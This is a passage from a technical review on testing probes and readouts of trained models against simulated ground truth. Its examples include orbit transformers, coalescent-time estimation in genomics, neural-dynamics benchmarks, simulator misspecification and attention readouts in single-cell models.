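A second transformer trained on a false law of gravity would be a good control for the frozen readout. In its training data, the star attracts each planet with a force proportional to distance, as a spring would, so the orbits are still ellipses but have the star at the centre instead of at a focus. The experimenter would try to read the inverse-square force from both networks. The second simulation does not use that force, so if it is equally readable in both networks, the readout depends only on position. If it is much easier to read in the first, training on gravity has produced something that the positions alone do not explain.

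Giving the planet a sudden push can distinguish a network that computes forces from one that fits ellipses. If a planet on a circular orbit with r = 1, v = 1 and GM = 1 is sped up to 1.2 without changing direction, its new orbit reaches out to a distance of 2.57 and takes 15.0 units of time instead of 6.3. A network that computes the force from recent positions should follow the new orbit after two observations. One that fits an ellipse to its whole history should at first predict a path between the old orbit and the new one. The network may also fail because no planet in its training data received a push, so the experimenter should run it again on only the positions after the push. If it then predicts correctly, the positions from before the push caused the error.

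Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, for which no simple curve describes the path. A network trained on both chaotic and non-chaotic systems would be more likely to learn a rule based on forces. Researchers could then test it on combinations of mass and distance left out of the training data.

Editing the representation would test more directly whether the model uses the law of gravity. If the experimenter doubles the star's mass inside the network, the predicted acceleration should double at every distance, and the path should match a new simulation with the heavier star. According to IAIFI, a physics and AI research institute, a study of transformers trained on oscillating systems used two correlational and two causal criteria to work out which numerical method the networks use. The same approach could show whether an orbit model computes forces or fits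 ellipses.

Testing whether fine-tuning caused the failure requires giving the frozen readout and the fine-tuned model the same labels, once from stars of a single mass and once from stars with a wide range of masses. If both do well with the wide range and badly with the single mass, the narrow labels caused the failure. If only the fine-tuned model does badly, and it does so with both sets of labels, fine-tuning caused it. The comparison should also include a network built to compute gravity. If that network fails the inductive bias probe after fine-tuning, then failing the probe is not evidence that the original transformer hadn't learned the law.

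## How to design a test against simulated ground truth

The dispute over orbits arose partly because the experimenters had not established what a pass or a failure on their tests would mean. With a simulator, experimenters can work out much of this in advance. In the example used here, a generative model trained on simulated genomes takes in two DNA sequences, and a readout estimates from the model's representation how long ago they last had a common ancestor. The model never receives a date during training.

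### The coalescent and msprime

Any two copies of a stretch of DNA descend from a single ancestral copy. The coalescent models their ancestry backwards in time to that copy. A population of N individuals with two copies of each chromosome has 2N copies per generation. If each copy has a random parent in the previous generation, two lineages have a 1/(2N) chance of sharing a parent copy in any one generation. The time T back to their common ancestor therefore closely approximates an exponential distribution with mean 2N generations. For N = 10,000, the mean and standard deviation are both about 20,000 generations.

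The simulator msprime is fast because it follows only the ancestors of the sampled genomes. The dates it records for the genomes' common ancestors are the ground truth for this test. Baumdicker and colleagues warn that the speed depends on assuming that mutations don't affect survival, which is often a poor approximation.

### The best attainable accuracy

Take two sequences of L letters, and suppose for now that there is no recombination, the process that joins pieces of a parent's two chromosome copies into one. Mutations occur at rate μ per letter per generation along both lineages, which have a combined length of 2T. The number of differences D then follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2μLT, if we ignore the rare letters that mutate twice. Multiplying the exponential distribution of T by the probability of D gives

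p(T | D) ∝ e^(−T/(2N)) · T^D e^(−2μLT) = T^D e^(−T (1/(2N) + 2μL))

This is a gamma distribution, and its mean and standard deviation are

mean = (D + 1) / (1/(2N) + 2μL)
standard deviation = √(D + 1) / (1/(2N) + 2μL)

With N = 10,000, μ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ and L = 10,000, the denominator is 0.0003. If the two sequences differ at five sites, the distribution of T has a mean of 20,000 generations and a standard deviation of about 8,200, and its central 90% runs from 8,700 to 35,000. No method can date this pair more precisely from these two sequences, because the positions of the differences contain no further information about T.

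Averaged over all pairs, the remaining variance is (2N)² / (1 + 4NμL), compared with (2N)² before anyone looks at the DNA. The highest possible R² is therefore

R² = 4NμL / (1 + 4NμL) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Here 4NμL, the average number of differences, is 5. The best estimate is a straight-line function of D, so counting differences already reaches the limit of 0.83. A probe score of 0.83 on a large network's representation is therefore not evidence that the network does more than count differences. A score well above 0.83 on many independent pairs would suggest a leak, or that the model received other information, such as more genomes from the same population.

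The limit also depends on the scale. If the probe predicts the natural logarithm of T, the same calculation gives a maximum R² of about 0.70, and the best estimate is no longer a linear function of D. The experimenter should therefore calculate the limit for the exact quantity the probe predicts.

Comparing the readout with the exact posterior mean, and not only with the true time, makes the test more sensitive. The readout's average squared error splits into two parts:

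error against T = error of the posterior mean against T + average squared gap between readout and posterior mean

The first part comes from the randomness of mutation, and no readout can reduce it. A readout with an R² of 0.80 is typically about 3,700 generations from the posterior mean, even though its R² is close to the limit of 0.83.

### What the training task rewards

Suppose the generative model goes through the two sequences together, letter by letter, and predicts whether the next pair of letters will differ. For a perfect predictor, that probability is

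P(next letters differ) ≈ 2μ × (posterior mean of T, given the letters so far)

Dividing the model's output by 2μ would then give the best estimate of T without any probe. A probe that finds this estimate in an inner layer may have found only the next-letter prediction, as with the Mess3 process.

Training also rewards that prediction only weakly. Only about one letter in 2,000 differs, so perfect knowledge of T would lower the average loss by just 0.0003 bits per letter, from a total of about 0.006. A model that always predicts the average rate would seem almost perfectly trained. Before probing, the experimenter should check that the model predicts better than that baseline. Having the model predict the number of differences in a longer window would strengthen the signal.

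### Why recombination and population history matter

Counting differences is enough only in the simplest case. *Efficient Coalescent Simulation and Genealogical Analysis for Large Sample Sizes* explains that, going back in time, recombination splits one ancestral chromosome into two, so neighbouring stretches of DNA can have different ancestors. T then varies along the sequence. At roughly the human rate of 10⁻⁸ recombinations per letter per generation, the history of two 10,000-letter sequences contains about four recombinations on average. A good estimate of T at one position has to give more weight to nearby differences, and how far to look depends on the data, so no count over a fixed window is optimal.

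The posterior no longer has a simple formula, but hidden Markov models with T as the hidden state come close to it. Schweiger and Durbin (2023), in *Ultrafast genome-wide inference of pairwise coalescence times*, describe one that keeps the gamma distribution as an approximation. At each letter, it adds 2μ to the denominator, and adds 1 to the shape D + 1 if the sequences differ there. This is the calculation above done one letter at a time. It then adjusts the distribution for the chance of a recombination. On a simulated genome with realistic settings, its estimates had a squared correlation of 0.80 with the true times, and three slower methods scored between 0.79 and 0.85. The true limit for that simulation is therefore at least 0.85, so a readout that scores 0.60 there has missed available information.

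Simulating changes in population size also helps distinguish a good readout from a simple count of differences. As an extreme case, suppose that half of all pairs have a common ancestor 5,000 generations ago and the other half 35,000 generations ago. The best estimates for one, three and five differences are then about 5,100, 9,800 and 32,000 generations, which is far from a straight line. The best straight line through the counts has an R² of 0.74, while the exact posterior mean reaches 0.91. A probe with an R² of 0.85 therefore does better than any linear function of the count. But a curve fitted to the counts would also reach 0.91, so the comparison should include that baseline too. The model needs to do more than transform a count only when the simulation includes recombination.

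### Building the simulations

The most obvious confounder is the mutation rate, because a high rate and an old ancestor both produce many differences. msprime simulates ancestry and mutations in separate steps, so an experimenter can keep the same ancestry and add new mutations at twice the rate. The differences roughly double while the true times stay the same, so the readout should not change. Without recombination, the sequences determine only the product μT, and no readout can pass this test unless it also receives the mutation rate. Recombination provides a second source of information about time. At a recombination rate r, the average distance from a given position to the next break on one side is 1/(2rT). With r = 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, that is 2,500 letters for an ancestor 20,000 generations ago and 50,000 letters for one 1,000 generations ago. A readout that stays steady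 when the mutation rate doubles, without being given that rate, must be using something like these distances. The experimenter can then vary r as well.

The test also needs simulations in which the variation of interest is absent, so that anyone interpreting peaks and dips along a real chromosome knows how large they would be by chance. The simulation can give every pair of sequences a common ancestor at the same date, say 20,000 generations ago. A very large population with a sudden, severe bottleneck at that date comes close to this. The number of differences between the two sequences still varies by chance, so the best readout for the ordinary population would return 10,000 generations for a pair with two differences and 33,000 for a pair with nine. Its readings would have a standard deviation of about 7,500 generations although the true times don't vary.

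Splitting pairs at random into training and test sets would make the test too easy. A sample of 50 genomes contains 1,225 pairs, but without recombination their family tree has at most 49 common ancestors, so T would be exactly the same for many training and test pairs. Nait Saada, Tsangalidou and colleagues avoided a related problem when training a network called CoalNN in *Inference of Coalescence Times and Variant Ages Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). For every pass of training, they ran 64 new simulations and took one pair from each.

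Holding out whole scenarios is stricter still. For example, the probe could be trained on constant and growing populations and tested on one that went through a bottleneck. The scenarios should also cover different ways of sampling individuals. Korfmann and colleagues found that cxt, their network for dating common ancestors, was slightly inaccurate for pairs from within one population in a simulation of Africans and Europeans. They suspect this is because its training samples usually mixed individuals from several populations.

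Finally, the experimenter should train the generative model several times from different random starting points and report the spread of scores. Refitting the probe on one trained model isn't a substitute, because another training run might produce a different representation.

### Bias and scale

Plotting a readout's estimates against the true times can make a perfect readout look faulty. In the example without recombination, the average estimate for pairs with a true time T is

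3,333 + (5/6) T

so pairs at 2,000 generations get an average estimate of 5,000, and pairs at 60,000 get about 53,000. Schweiger and Durbin saw the same pull towards the average in all four methods they tested. It follows from combining weak evidence with knowledge of what is typical. The appropriate check is to group pairs by their estimate. Among pairs with an estimate near 20,000, the average true time should be 20,000. An estimate of D/(2μL) would remove the pull towards the average, but its R² is only 0.80.

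Errors of scale are easy to miss if the only score is a correlation. Doubling every estimate leaves the squared correlation at 0.83 but lowers R², as defined for probes, to −1. This matters for dates because using half the correct mutation rate would roughly double them.

### Calibration and coverage

A readout should also state how uncertain it is, and a single simulated pair can't show whether the stated uncertainty is right. Suppose the true time is 8,000 generations and the sequences happen to have five differences. The exact 90% interval starts at 8,700 and misses the truth, as 90% intervals should one time in ten. A faulty method with intervals twice as wide could have included it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, make this point and propose a test that uses many simulations:

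1. Draw a true time T from the coalescent.
2. Simulate two sequences with that common ancestor.
3. Draw 99 possible times from the readout's distribution for these sequences.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than T. This rank is between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat thousands of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the readout returns the exact posterior, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape means the distributions are too narrow on average, because the truth falls outside them too often. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the readout's dates tend to be too recent, high ranks are too common.

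Most probes return only a number, so the experimenter has to add the uncertainty. A simple way is to put the same margin around every estimate, chosen so that 90% of the intervals contain the truth. These intervals would be too wide for recent ancestors and too narrow for ancient ones, because the correct standard deviation ranges from 3,300 generations for a pair with no differences to 13,300 for a pair with 15. The experimenter should therefore check coverage separately for small and large estimates.

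The original form of the test has a serious flaw. A readout that ignores the DNA and always returns the exponential distribution with mean 20,000 produces a perfectly flat histogram, so it passes. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, and recommend the likelihood in particular. Here, this means calculating the probability of the observed D for the true time and for each of the 99 drawn times. If the readout has ignored the DNA, the true time usually gives D a higher probability than most of the draws do, and the ranks cluster near the top.

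An interval can have correct coverage on average without having it at every true value, as Tang and Allen (2026) point out in *RECAP*. In the example, the exact 90% interval contains a true time of 20,000 generations in 93% of simulations, but a true time of 1,000 in only 78%. It never contains a true time of 100, because the interval starts at about 170 even when a pair has no differences. Fewer than 1% of pairs are that recent, so they hardly affect the average, but the interval would be useless for a study of recent ancestry. Tang and Allen's method instead simulates data at many candidate values to measure how large an error is normal at each, and saves computation by pooling candidates whose errors behave alike.

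All these checks take the simulator for granted, so a flat histogram gives no assurance about real data if the simulator is misspecified.

### cxt as the comparator

A readout should then be compared with cxt, a model trained directly on the true times. cxt divides a million letters of DNA into 500 windows. For each window, it uses the differences between the two chosen chromosomes, how common each mutation is among 50 chromosomes in the sample, and its own estimates for earlier windows. It then assigns a probability to each of 324 ranges of time and draws one. Repeating the whole process 15 times gives 15 possible histories, from which one can calculate an average and an interval.

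Korfmann and colleagues compared it with two conventional methods, Singer and SMC++. They combined Singer with Polegon, a program that refines Singer's dates. *Robust and accurate Bayesian inference of genome-wide genealogies for hundreds of genomes*, which introduced Singer, reports that Singer was the most accurate of the methods it tested on simulated pairs. SMC++ is mainly a tool for estimating past population sizes. The table gives mean squared errors.

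| Method | Constant population | Fluctuating population |
|---|---|---|
| cxt, trained on a constant population | 0.253 | 0.750 |
| cxt, trained on many histories | not given | 0.180 |
| Singer with Polegon | 0.247 | 0.213 |
| SMC++ | 0.869 | 1.792 |

According to the documentation of fastcxt, the successor to cxt, cxt's time ranges are evenly spaced in the logarithm of time. If the errors are in natural logarithms, 0.25 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.6. The logarithm of an exponentially distributed time has a variance of 1.64, so cxt's skill on the constant population would be below 0.85. This figure isn't directly comparable with the limit of 0.70 for two sequences, because cxt uses 50 chromosomes and estimates an average over each window.

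cxt did reasonably well on five species that were not in its training simulations, including the pig and the gorilla, but Singer with Polegon had lower errors in most scenarios. cxt's intervals contained the true value about as often as stated, except in windows at the edges of a stretch, where it has less context. For a simulated mosquito population, its error rose from 0.11 to 0.57 when the windows shrank from 2,000 letters to 200, because each window then contained fewer mutations. Readouts at different resolutions need separate comparisons.

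CoalNN's published root mean squared error, with recombination included, was 11,278 generations for a population of 10,000, the size used in the worked example. Always guessing the average would give an error of 20,000, so CoalNN's skill was about 0.68, well below the limit of 0.83 without recombination, even though its mutation rate was slightly higher. The gap doesn't measure how much more accurate CoalNN could have been, because it learned to predict the logarithm of the time and its training favoured recent ancestors.

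For a fair comparison, the readout and the trained network need the same information. If the generative model takes in two sequences, its readout should be compared with a version of cxt trained on two sequences. Because cxt trains without the mutation rate and uses it afterwards to correct the scale of its dates, the readout should be allowed the same correction.

### A benchmark for neural activity

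Neuroscientists have built a shared set of such tests for the models they fit to recorded neurons, because they can't directly observe a circuit's dynamics, the rules by which its activity changes over time. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) introduced simulated circuits with known rules for this purpose. It was published in October 2026 as *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*.

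The team first trains a network to perform a task, such as remembering three bits or moving a simulated arm to a target. It turns the network's internal activity into simulated spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, and fits a second model to the spikes. Because the first network is fully known, the team can compare the second model with it on three scores:

- Rate R² measures how well the model reproduces the true firing rates.
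- State R² measures how well the true internal state predicts the model's internal state.
- Input R² measures how well the model infers the signals that reached the circuit from outside.

State R² measures how well the true state predicts a model's internal activity, whereas a probe predicts the true state from that activity. Kutluozen and colleagues reversed their regression in the same way. Suppose the true state can be read perfectly from a fitted model's internal activity, but a fifth of the variation in that activity is unrelated to anything in the circuit. A probe for the true state would still score 1, but State R² would be 0.8 because it also detects structure in the model that has no counterpart in the circuit.

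Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models to the three-bit task, with five random starting points at each of seven sizes. The smallest models failed to reproduce the firing rates. The larger ones reproduced them well, but the bigger they were, the more structure they had that the true system lacked. In another task, the true network stores a signal by shifting the timing of an oscillation. As the fitted models grew, Rate R² improved from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Their internal activity suggested that the circuit stores the signal in the level of firing, so a researcher who chose the model with the best fit would have been led towards the wrong mechanism.

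The arm task shows why a test needs a baseline computed from the input alone. A simple linear model, which had failed on the easier three-bit task, seemed to capture the arm network's state. But the model had received the arm's position and muscle signals as input, and these already contained much of the structure.

The simulations also let the team test scores that can be computed without the ground truth. One score measures how well a model's internal state can be recovered from the firing rates it predicts, because structure that is absent from the simulated system often has no effect on those rates. Across the 35 models, this score closely followed State R², which gives researchers some reason to use it on real recordings.

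Versteeg and colleagues have no such substitute for Input R². When the models also had to infer the circuit's inputs, some reproduced its activity almost exactly but had none of the stable states in which the true network stores its three bits, because the inferred inputs carried the memory instead. The researchers expect that resolving this ambiguity in real brains will take recordings from several areas and experiments that disturb the circuit.

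## Whether a readout validated in simulation holds on real data

A readout that passes every test against a simulator has proved itself only on simulated data. Trusting it on real data takes a further argument:

1. The readout is accurate on simulated data.
2. Real data resemble the simulated data in the respects that matter to the readout.
3. So the readout is accurate on real data.

An experimenter can check the first premise as precisely as computing time allows. The second is weaker because fully checking it would require the true values, which real data lack. It can still hold if the simulator is unrealistic in some ways. For a readout that counts differences between two sequences, simulating DNA with the wrong share of G and C does little harm, but using the wrong mutation rate is a serious error.

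The risk depends on what the generative model was trained on. cxt, the network that dates common ancestors, was trained only on simulations, so a false assumption in the simulator can distort both its representations and its dates. Evo 2 and scGPT were trained on real data. If a researcher calibrates a readout of Evo 2 on simulated genomes, the simulator's errors can affect the readings only through the calibration. But because Evo 2 wasn't trained on simulated genomes, its vectors for them may lie far from its vectors for real genomes, and a calibration curve fitted to the simulated genomes may not hold for real ones.

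### How a wrong simulator biases an estimate

The bias can be calculated exactly in the example of two sequences without recombination. The best readout for a population of 10,000 estimates the age of the common ancestor as (D + 1)/0.0003 generations, where D is the number of differences in 10,000 letters. Suppose the real population has only 2,000 individuals. On average, a pair of its sequences has a common ancestor 4,000 generations ago and differs at one site, so the average estimate is 2/0.0003, or about 6,700 generations. The estimates are too high because the simulator assumes older ancestors are typical. With sequences ten times as long, the average estimate would be about 4,300, because the assumption has less influence when there are more data.

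Longer sequences don't correct the error from simulating with the wrong mutation rate, and here they make it slightly worse. If the population size is right but the real mutation rate is half the simulated one, the average estimate is about 11,700 generations for the short sequences and 10,200 for the long ones, while the true average is 20,000.

*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes these two cases, a simulator with the wrong mechanism and one with the wrong typical values, from a third, in which the real observation lies outside anything the simulator produced. Neural networks are especially vulnerable in this third case. According to *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026), a conventional method that calculates likelihoods will, given enough data, converge on the parameter values that bring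 the wrong model closest to the real process. That answer is wrong but has a clear meaning. A network has to extrapolate from its training examples, which Kelly and Frazier (2026) identify as a source of unreliable results in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*. *MA-SBI* (2026) warns that even a small mismatch can ruin a network's estimates on real benchmarks.

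Training on the wrong population history does not always do severe damage. Nait Saada and colleagues trained their dating network, CoalNN, on a simulated European history and applied it to a population of constant size. Its average error was 2.8% lower than that of ASMC, a conventional method that also assumed the European history. When that assumption was correct, CoalNN's error was 2.3% lower. The wrong history therefore harmed CoalNN's accuracy no more than ASMC's, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either method lost.

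### Domain adaptation

One remedy is to train the network to ignore differences between simulated and real data. *Domain-adaptive neural networks improve supervised machine learning* (Mo and Siepel, 2023) applied this to two genetic methods, SIA and ReLERNN. SIA detects selective sweeps, in which a beneficial mutation spreads quickly through a population, and estimates the strength of selection. ReLERNN estimates recombination rates.

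In the adapted versions, the early layers feed two branches. One learns to predict the quantity of interest from simulated examples with known answers. The other, the domain classifier, learns to tell simulated examples from real ones, whose answers don't need to be known. During training, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed back from the classifier, so the early layers change in ways that make the classifier's task harder.

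To measure the benefit, Mo and Siepel used a second, more complex simulator in place of reality. In one experiment, only the "real" data included background selection, the loss of harmless variation near genes as selection removes harmful mutations. In the other, the simulator used for training had the wrong population history. For ReLERNN, the average error in the recombination rate (in units of 10⁻⁹ per letter per generation) was as follows:

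| What the training simulations got wrong | Standard network | Adapted network |
|---|---|---|
| No background selection | 5.60 | 4.41 |
| Constant population size | 8.06 | 5.45 |

The adapted SIA came close to a network trained on labelled "real" data, which would not be available in practice. But when Mo and Siepel combined a severe population bottleneck with background selection and an eightfold error in the recombination rate, the adapted version had almost no power to detect sweeps. It also did worse than the standard version when all the unlabelled "real" examples were sweeps.

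That last failure points to a basic limit of the method. If adaptation succeeds completely, the network's representations of real and simulated pairs have the same distribution, so the average estimate must be the same for both. For the real population of 2,000, that estimate would be 20,000 generations, much further from the correct 4,000 than the 6,700 that the readout gives without adaptation. The real sequences differ from the simulated ones partly because their ancestors are more recent, and adaptation removes this evidence along with the irrelevant differences.

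Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, found this pattern in two benchmarks. Their training loss has the form

loss = error on simulated data + λ × (distance between real and simulated representations)

A larger λ helped when the real data contained noise that the simulator lacked, but hurt when the simulator assumed the wrong typical values. An earlier study reported that the method also works when the typical values are wrong, but it used only one dataset, and Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce the result.

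Newer work on ancient DNA reports smaller gains than Mo and Siepel's. *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps* (Harris, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used an adapted network to detect sweeps in 708 ancient genomes from Europe. In tests where a second simulator replaced the real data, the adapted network did modestly better than a standard network under every mismatch, but never as well as a network trained on correct simulations. It did slightly better with a wrong population history than with a wrong rate of missing data. The team attributes this to missing data destroying part of the signal, whereas a different history leaves the main marks of a sweep in place.

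### A model trained on real genomes

*Popformer* is the closest test so far of a readout that combines a representation learned from real data with a calibration from simulations. Zong, Friedler and Mathieson (2026) trained a transformer on 260,000 stretches of real human genomes by hiding 75% of the variants and having it fill them in. They then used simulated sweeps to train a linear classifier on its representations. In one version they froze the transformer, which makes the classifier a probe. In another they fine-tuned the transformer too, and in a third they skipped the training on real genomes.

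The fine-tuned version reached an AUROC of 0.93 on simulated Europeans. The team also tested what happens when the simulations have the wrong population history, using a separate simulated population in place of the real genomes. In this test, the frozen version generalized best of the three to severe bottlenecks.

The true history of selection in real genomes is unknown, so the team labeled regions as selected if an earlier study had reported them as selected, and as neutral if ancient DNA shows little sign of selection there. The strong results on simulations did not carry over to real genomes. Tajima's D, a simple statistic that compares two measures of genetic diversity, usually matched the list of selected regions best, although the fine-tuned Popformer did better in East Asian and Yoruba samples. The frozen Popformer did worse than both.

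The comparison favours Tajima's D somewhat, because the earlier study found its regions partly by looking for low diversity. That bias can't explain why the ranking of the three versions of Popformer changed. Zong and colleagues suggest that the simulated test varied only population history, whereas real genomes also differ from simulations in other ways, such as errors in reading the DNA. If so, the test that the frozen version passed didn't measure how well it handles those other differences.

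The calibration may be more fragile than the representation. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tested networks on real radio measurements, using a simulator known to be wrong. Keeping the learned summary of the data but replacing the last step with a slower search that reruns the simulator gave a much better fit to the measurements. This evidence is indirect, because the summary came from simulated data and a good fit doesn't prove that the estimated parameters are right.

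### Detecting inputs unlike the simulations

The domain classifier can also help detect a mismatch between simulated and real data. In Mo and Siepel's experiments, it generally started with a lower loss when the mismatch was more severe, because the two kinds of data were easier to tell apart. When there was no mismatch, it never did much better than guessing. They suggest finding out which properties of the data the classifier relies on and adding the missing processes to the simulator.

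A second warning sign is that several trained networks give different readings on the real data. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes networks that did about equally well on held-out simulations but gave noticeably different answers for the real galaxies. Good scores on simulations show only that a network works on inputs like the simulated ones, so networks with similar scores can still disagree on other inputs.

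Neither warning shows whether a difference matters. A classifier could separate real from simulated genomes by a quirk of the sequencing machine that has no effect on the readout. The opposite error, in which the inputs look normal but the reading is wrong, is worse. It can happen when two different histories produce the same data.

*Can genomic analysis actually estimate past population size?* (Bansal and Nichols, 2025) gives an example in which the estimate shows a decline that never happened. A common family of methods estimates past population size from the rate at which pairs of lineages meet in a common ancestor, assuming that the species is one well-mixed population. Suppose the species has instead always consisted of five groups of 1,000 individuals that occasionally exchange migrants. Traced back in time, two lineages from the same group at first meet as quickly as they would in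 a population of 1,000. Pairs that don't meet early end up in different groups, and then take longer to meet than they would in a single population of 5,000. The estimate therefore shows a large population that has shrunk. This can happen even if the dates of the common ancestors are accurate, because the error comes from converting those dates into a number of individuals.

### Deliberately wrong simulators

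A more direct check is to test the readout on simulators that break the assumptions behind its calibration. The galaxy study tested its network on two simulators it had not been trained on, and its estimates of σ₈, which measures how unevenly matter is spread through the universe, were biased on both. The study calls passing such a test a necessary condition for trusting the inference.

Under the stricter of two interpretations of these tests, simulation can only refute a readout. If a readout fails when the simulator changes slightly, it is unlikely to work on real data, which differ more. But passing shows only that it works under the changes researchers thought to test. If every simulator assumes a single well-mixed population, adding more simulators will not expose the error that Bansal and Nichols describe.

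On the other view, a wide enough range of simulators gives positive support for trusting a readout on real data. For example, cxt's error on a fluctuating population fell sharply when its training covered many population histories, and it did reasonably well on five new species. A readout that failed on 14% of the kinds of process that occur in nature would have only a 5% chance of passing on 20 simulators drawn at random from them, so a readout that passes on all 20 probably has a lower failure rate.

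The weakest part of this argument is the assumption of a random draw. Simulators share software and assumptions, and cxt's five new species came from a later version of the same catalogue as its training data. Popformer's frozen version is an example of what can go wrong when the tests vary one property and real data differ in another. Testing on a wide range of simulators therefore shows that the readout is accurate if the real process lies within that range, but evidence that it does has to come from real data.

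A readout from a model like Evo 2 may fail in simulation simply because the simulated DNA is unlike the model's training data. The failure refutes the readout only if the experimenter can rule this out.

Widening the range also makes the estimates less precise. If the simulations let the mutation rate vary fourfold, two sequences without recombination can't be dated to much better than a factor of four, however long they are. *A Systematic Review* of deep learning in evolutionary genomics notes more generally that these methods make accuracy depend more on the realism and coverage of the simulations.

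### Agreement with independent methods

Agreement between methods is useful evidence to the extent that they could have failed in different ways. For example, several programs that infer population size from the times at which lineages meet would all report the same false decline for the five groups.

Estimates of the strength of selection in Europeans can agree closely for one gene variant and differ widely for another. For the variant that lets adults digest milk, Mo and Siepel's adapted network estimated an advantage of 0.0097 per generation, the standard network 0.010, and earlier studies about 0.01. For a variant in the pigmentation gene *ASIP*, the adapted network estimated 0.0057, the standard network 0.0019, and earlier studies 0.0974. The true values are unknown, but at least two of the three *ASIP* estimates must be badly wrong.

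Harris and colleagues used two checks of this kind on the 48 sweeps they found in ancient genomes. First, they retrained the network with different simulators, and it detected more than 40 of the sweeps again. The classification of sweep type was less stable. The original network classified all 48 as hard sweeps, which start from a single copy of a mutation. A network trained with a different model of soft sweeps, which start from several copies, found 53 sweeps. It classified 9 as soft and 6 as changing type over time, though with low confidence. Second, the team calculated H12, an established statistic that needs no network. H12 was distinguishable from its values in neutral simulations for 23 of the 48 sweeps. The rest could be real sweeps that H12 is too weak to detect, or false positives.

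Another independent check is to predict a property of the real data that was not used in the fitting. *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* fitted models of ancient populations, then compared their predictions with a separate statistic based on variants shared with Neanderthals. The models matched this statistic better than rival models that other researchers had fitted to it directly.

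### Interventions on the real system

When people intervene in a population, the record of what changed and when supplies part of the missing ground truth. Spraying with the insecticide dieldrin provided an unplanned test of this kind for cxt. Mosquitoes in Nigeria became resistant about 18 months after spraying began in 1954, through a mutation in the gene *Rdl*. Korfmann and colleagues found unusually recent common ancestors around *Rdl* in Ghana, where resistance is common, and nothing unusual in Uganda, where it is absent. The pattern across countries is therefore right. The dates are harder to judge, because even the youngest are hundreds to thousands of years old, long before the spraying. The team suggests that the mutation may already have existed at low frequency, and that the estimates average over neighbouring sites instead of dating the mutation itself.

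Planned experiments allow much larger tests. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov used them to examine a popular readout of scGPT and Geneformer, the attention weight between two genes, which researchers take as a sign that one regulates the other. If this is correct, turning down a gene should mainly affect the genes that attention connects it to.

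The main test used Geneformer and published CRISPRi data on more than 640,000 leukaemia cells (K562), in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time:

1. Compute the attention between the chosen gene and every other gene, using untreated cells only.
2. Rank the other genes by this attention.
3. Find the genes whose activity actually changed in the treated cells.
4. Calculate the AUROC for separating the genes that changed from those that did not.

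Kendiukhov used brain data to select layer 13 in advance, then compared attention with two simpler kinds of score. One was the correlation between the two genes' activity in untreated cells, or co-expression. The other used properties of a single gene, such as how much its activity varies from cell to cell. The table also gives results for a second cell type, from the retina (RPE1).

| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
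|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Co-expression | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average activity and share of cells with no detected activity | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the experimenters turn down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It still predicts well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Attention's score of 0.704 would have looked like a success without this variance baseline. The combined test on K562 covered 280 perturbed genes and about 560,000 pairs, enough to detect an improvement of 0.005.

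The paper's title fits the K562 result, where attention and co-expression were indistinguishable, better than it fits the others. Attention did clearly better than co-expression in retinal cells, and worse (0.55 against 0.65) in an experiment that turned genes up instead of down. In both K562 and retinal cells, however, attention added nothing to the properties of single genes.

Kendiukhov also removed attention heads from Geneformer. Removing up to 50 of its 324 heads, starting with those that best matched known regulation, did not significantly change the AUROC, whereas removing 20 random heads lowered it from 0.704 to 0.697. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the heads that match known regulation are concentrated in the late layers, while the baseline of 0.704 is the layer-13 score. A change to a later layer can't affect attention in layer 13, so if all the scores came from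 layer 13, removing many of these heads could not have made a difference.

Experimental data are also an imperfect substitute for ground truth. Turning down one gene can affect others several steps downstream, so even a perfect map of direct regulation might score well below 1. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no positive control shows that the tests would detect regulation if attention contained it. The negative result also covers only attention, so the network could still represent regulation elsewhere. In Kendiukhov's sparse-autoencoder test, however, Geneformer's features matched known targets for only 6.2% of the regulators.
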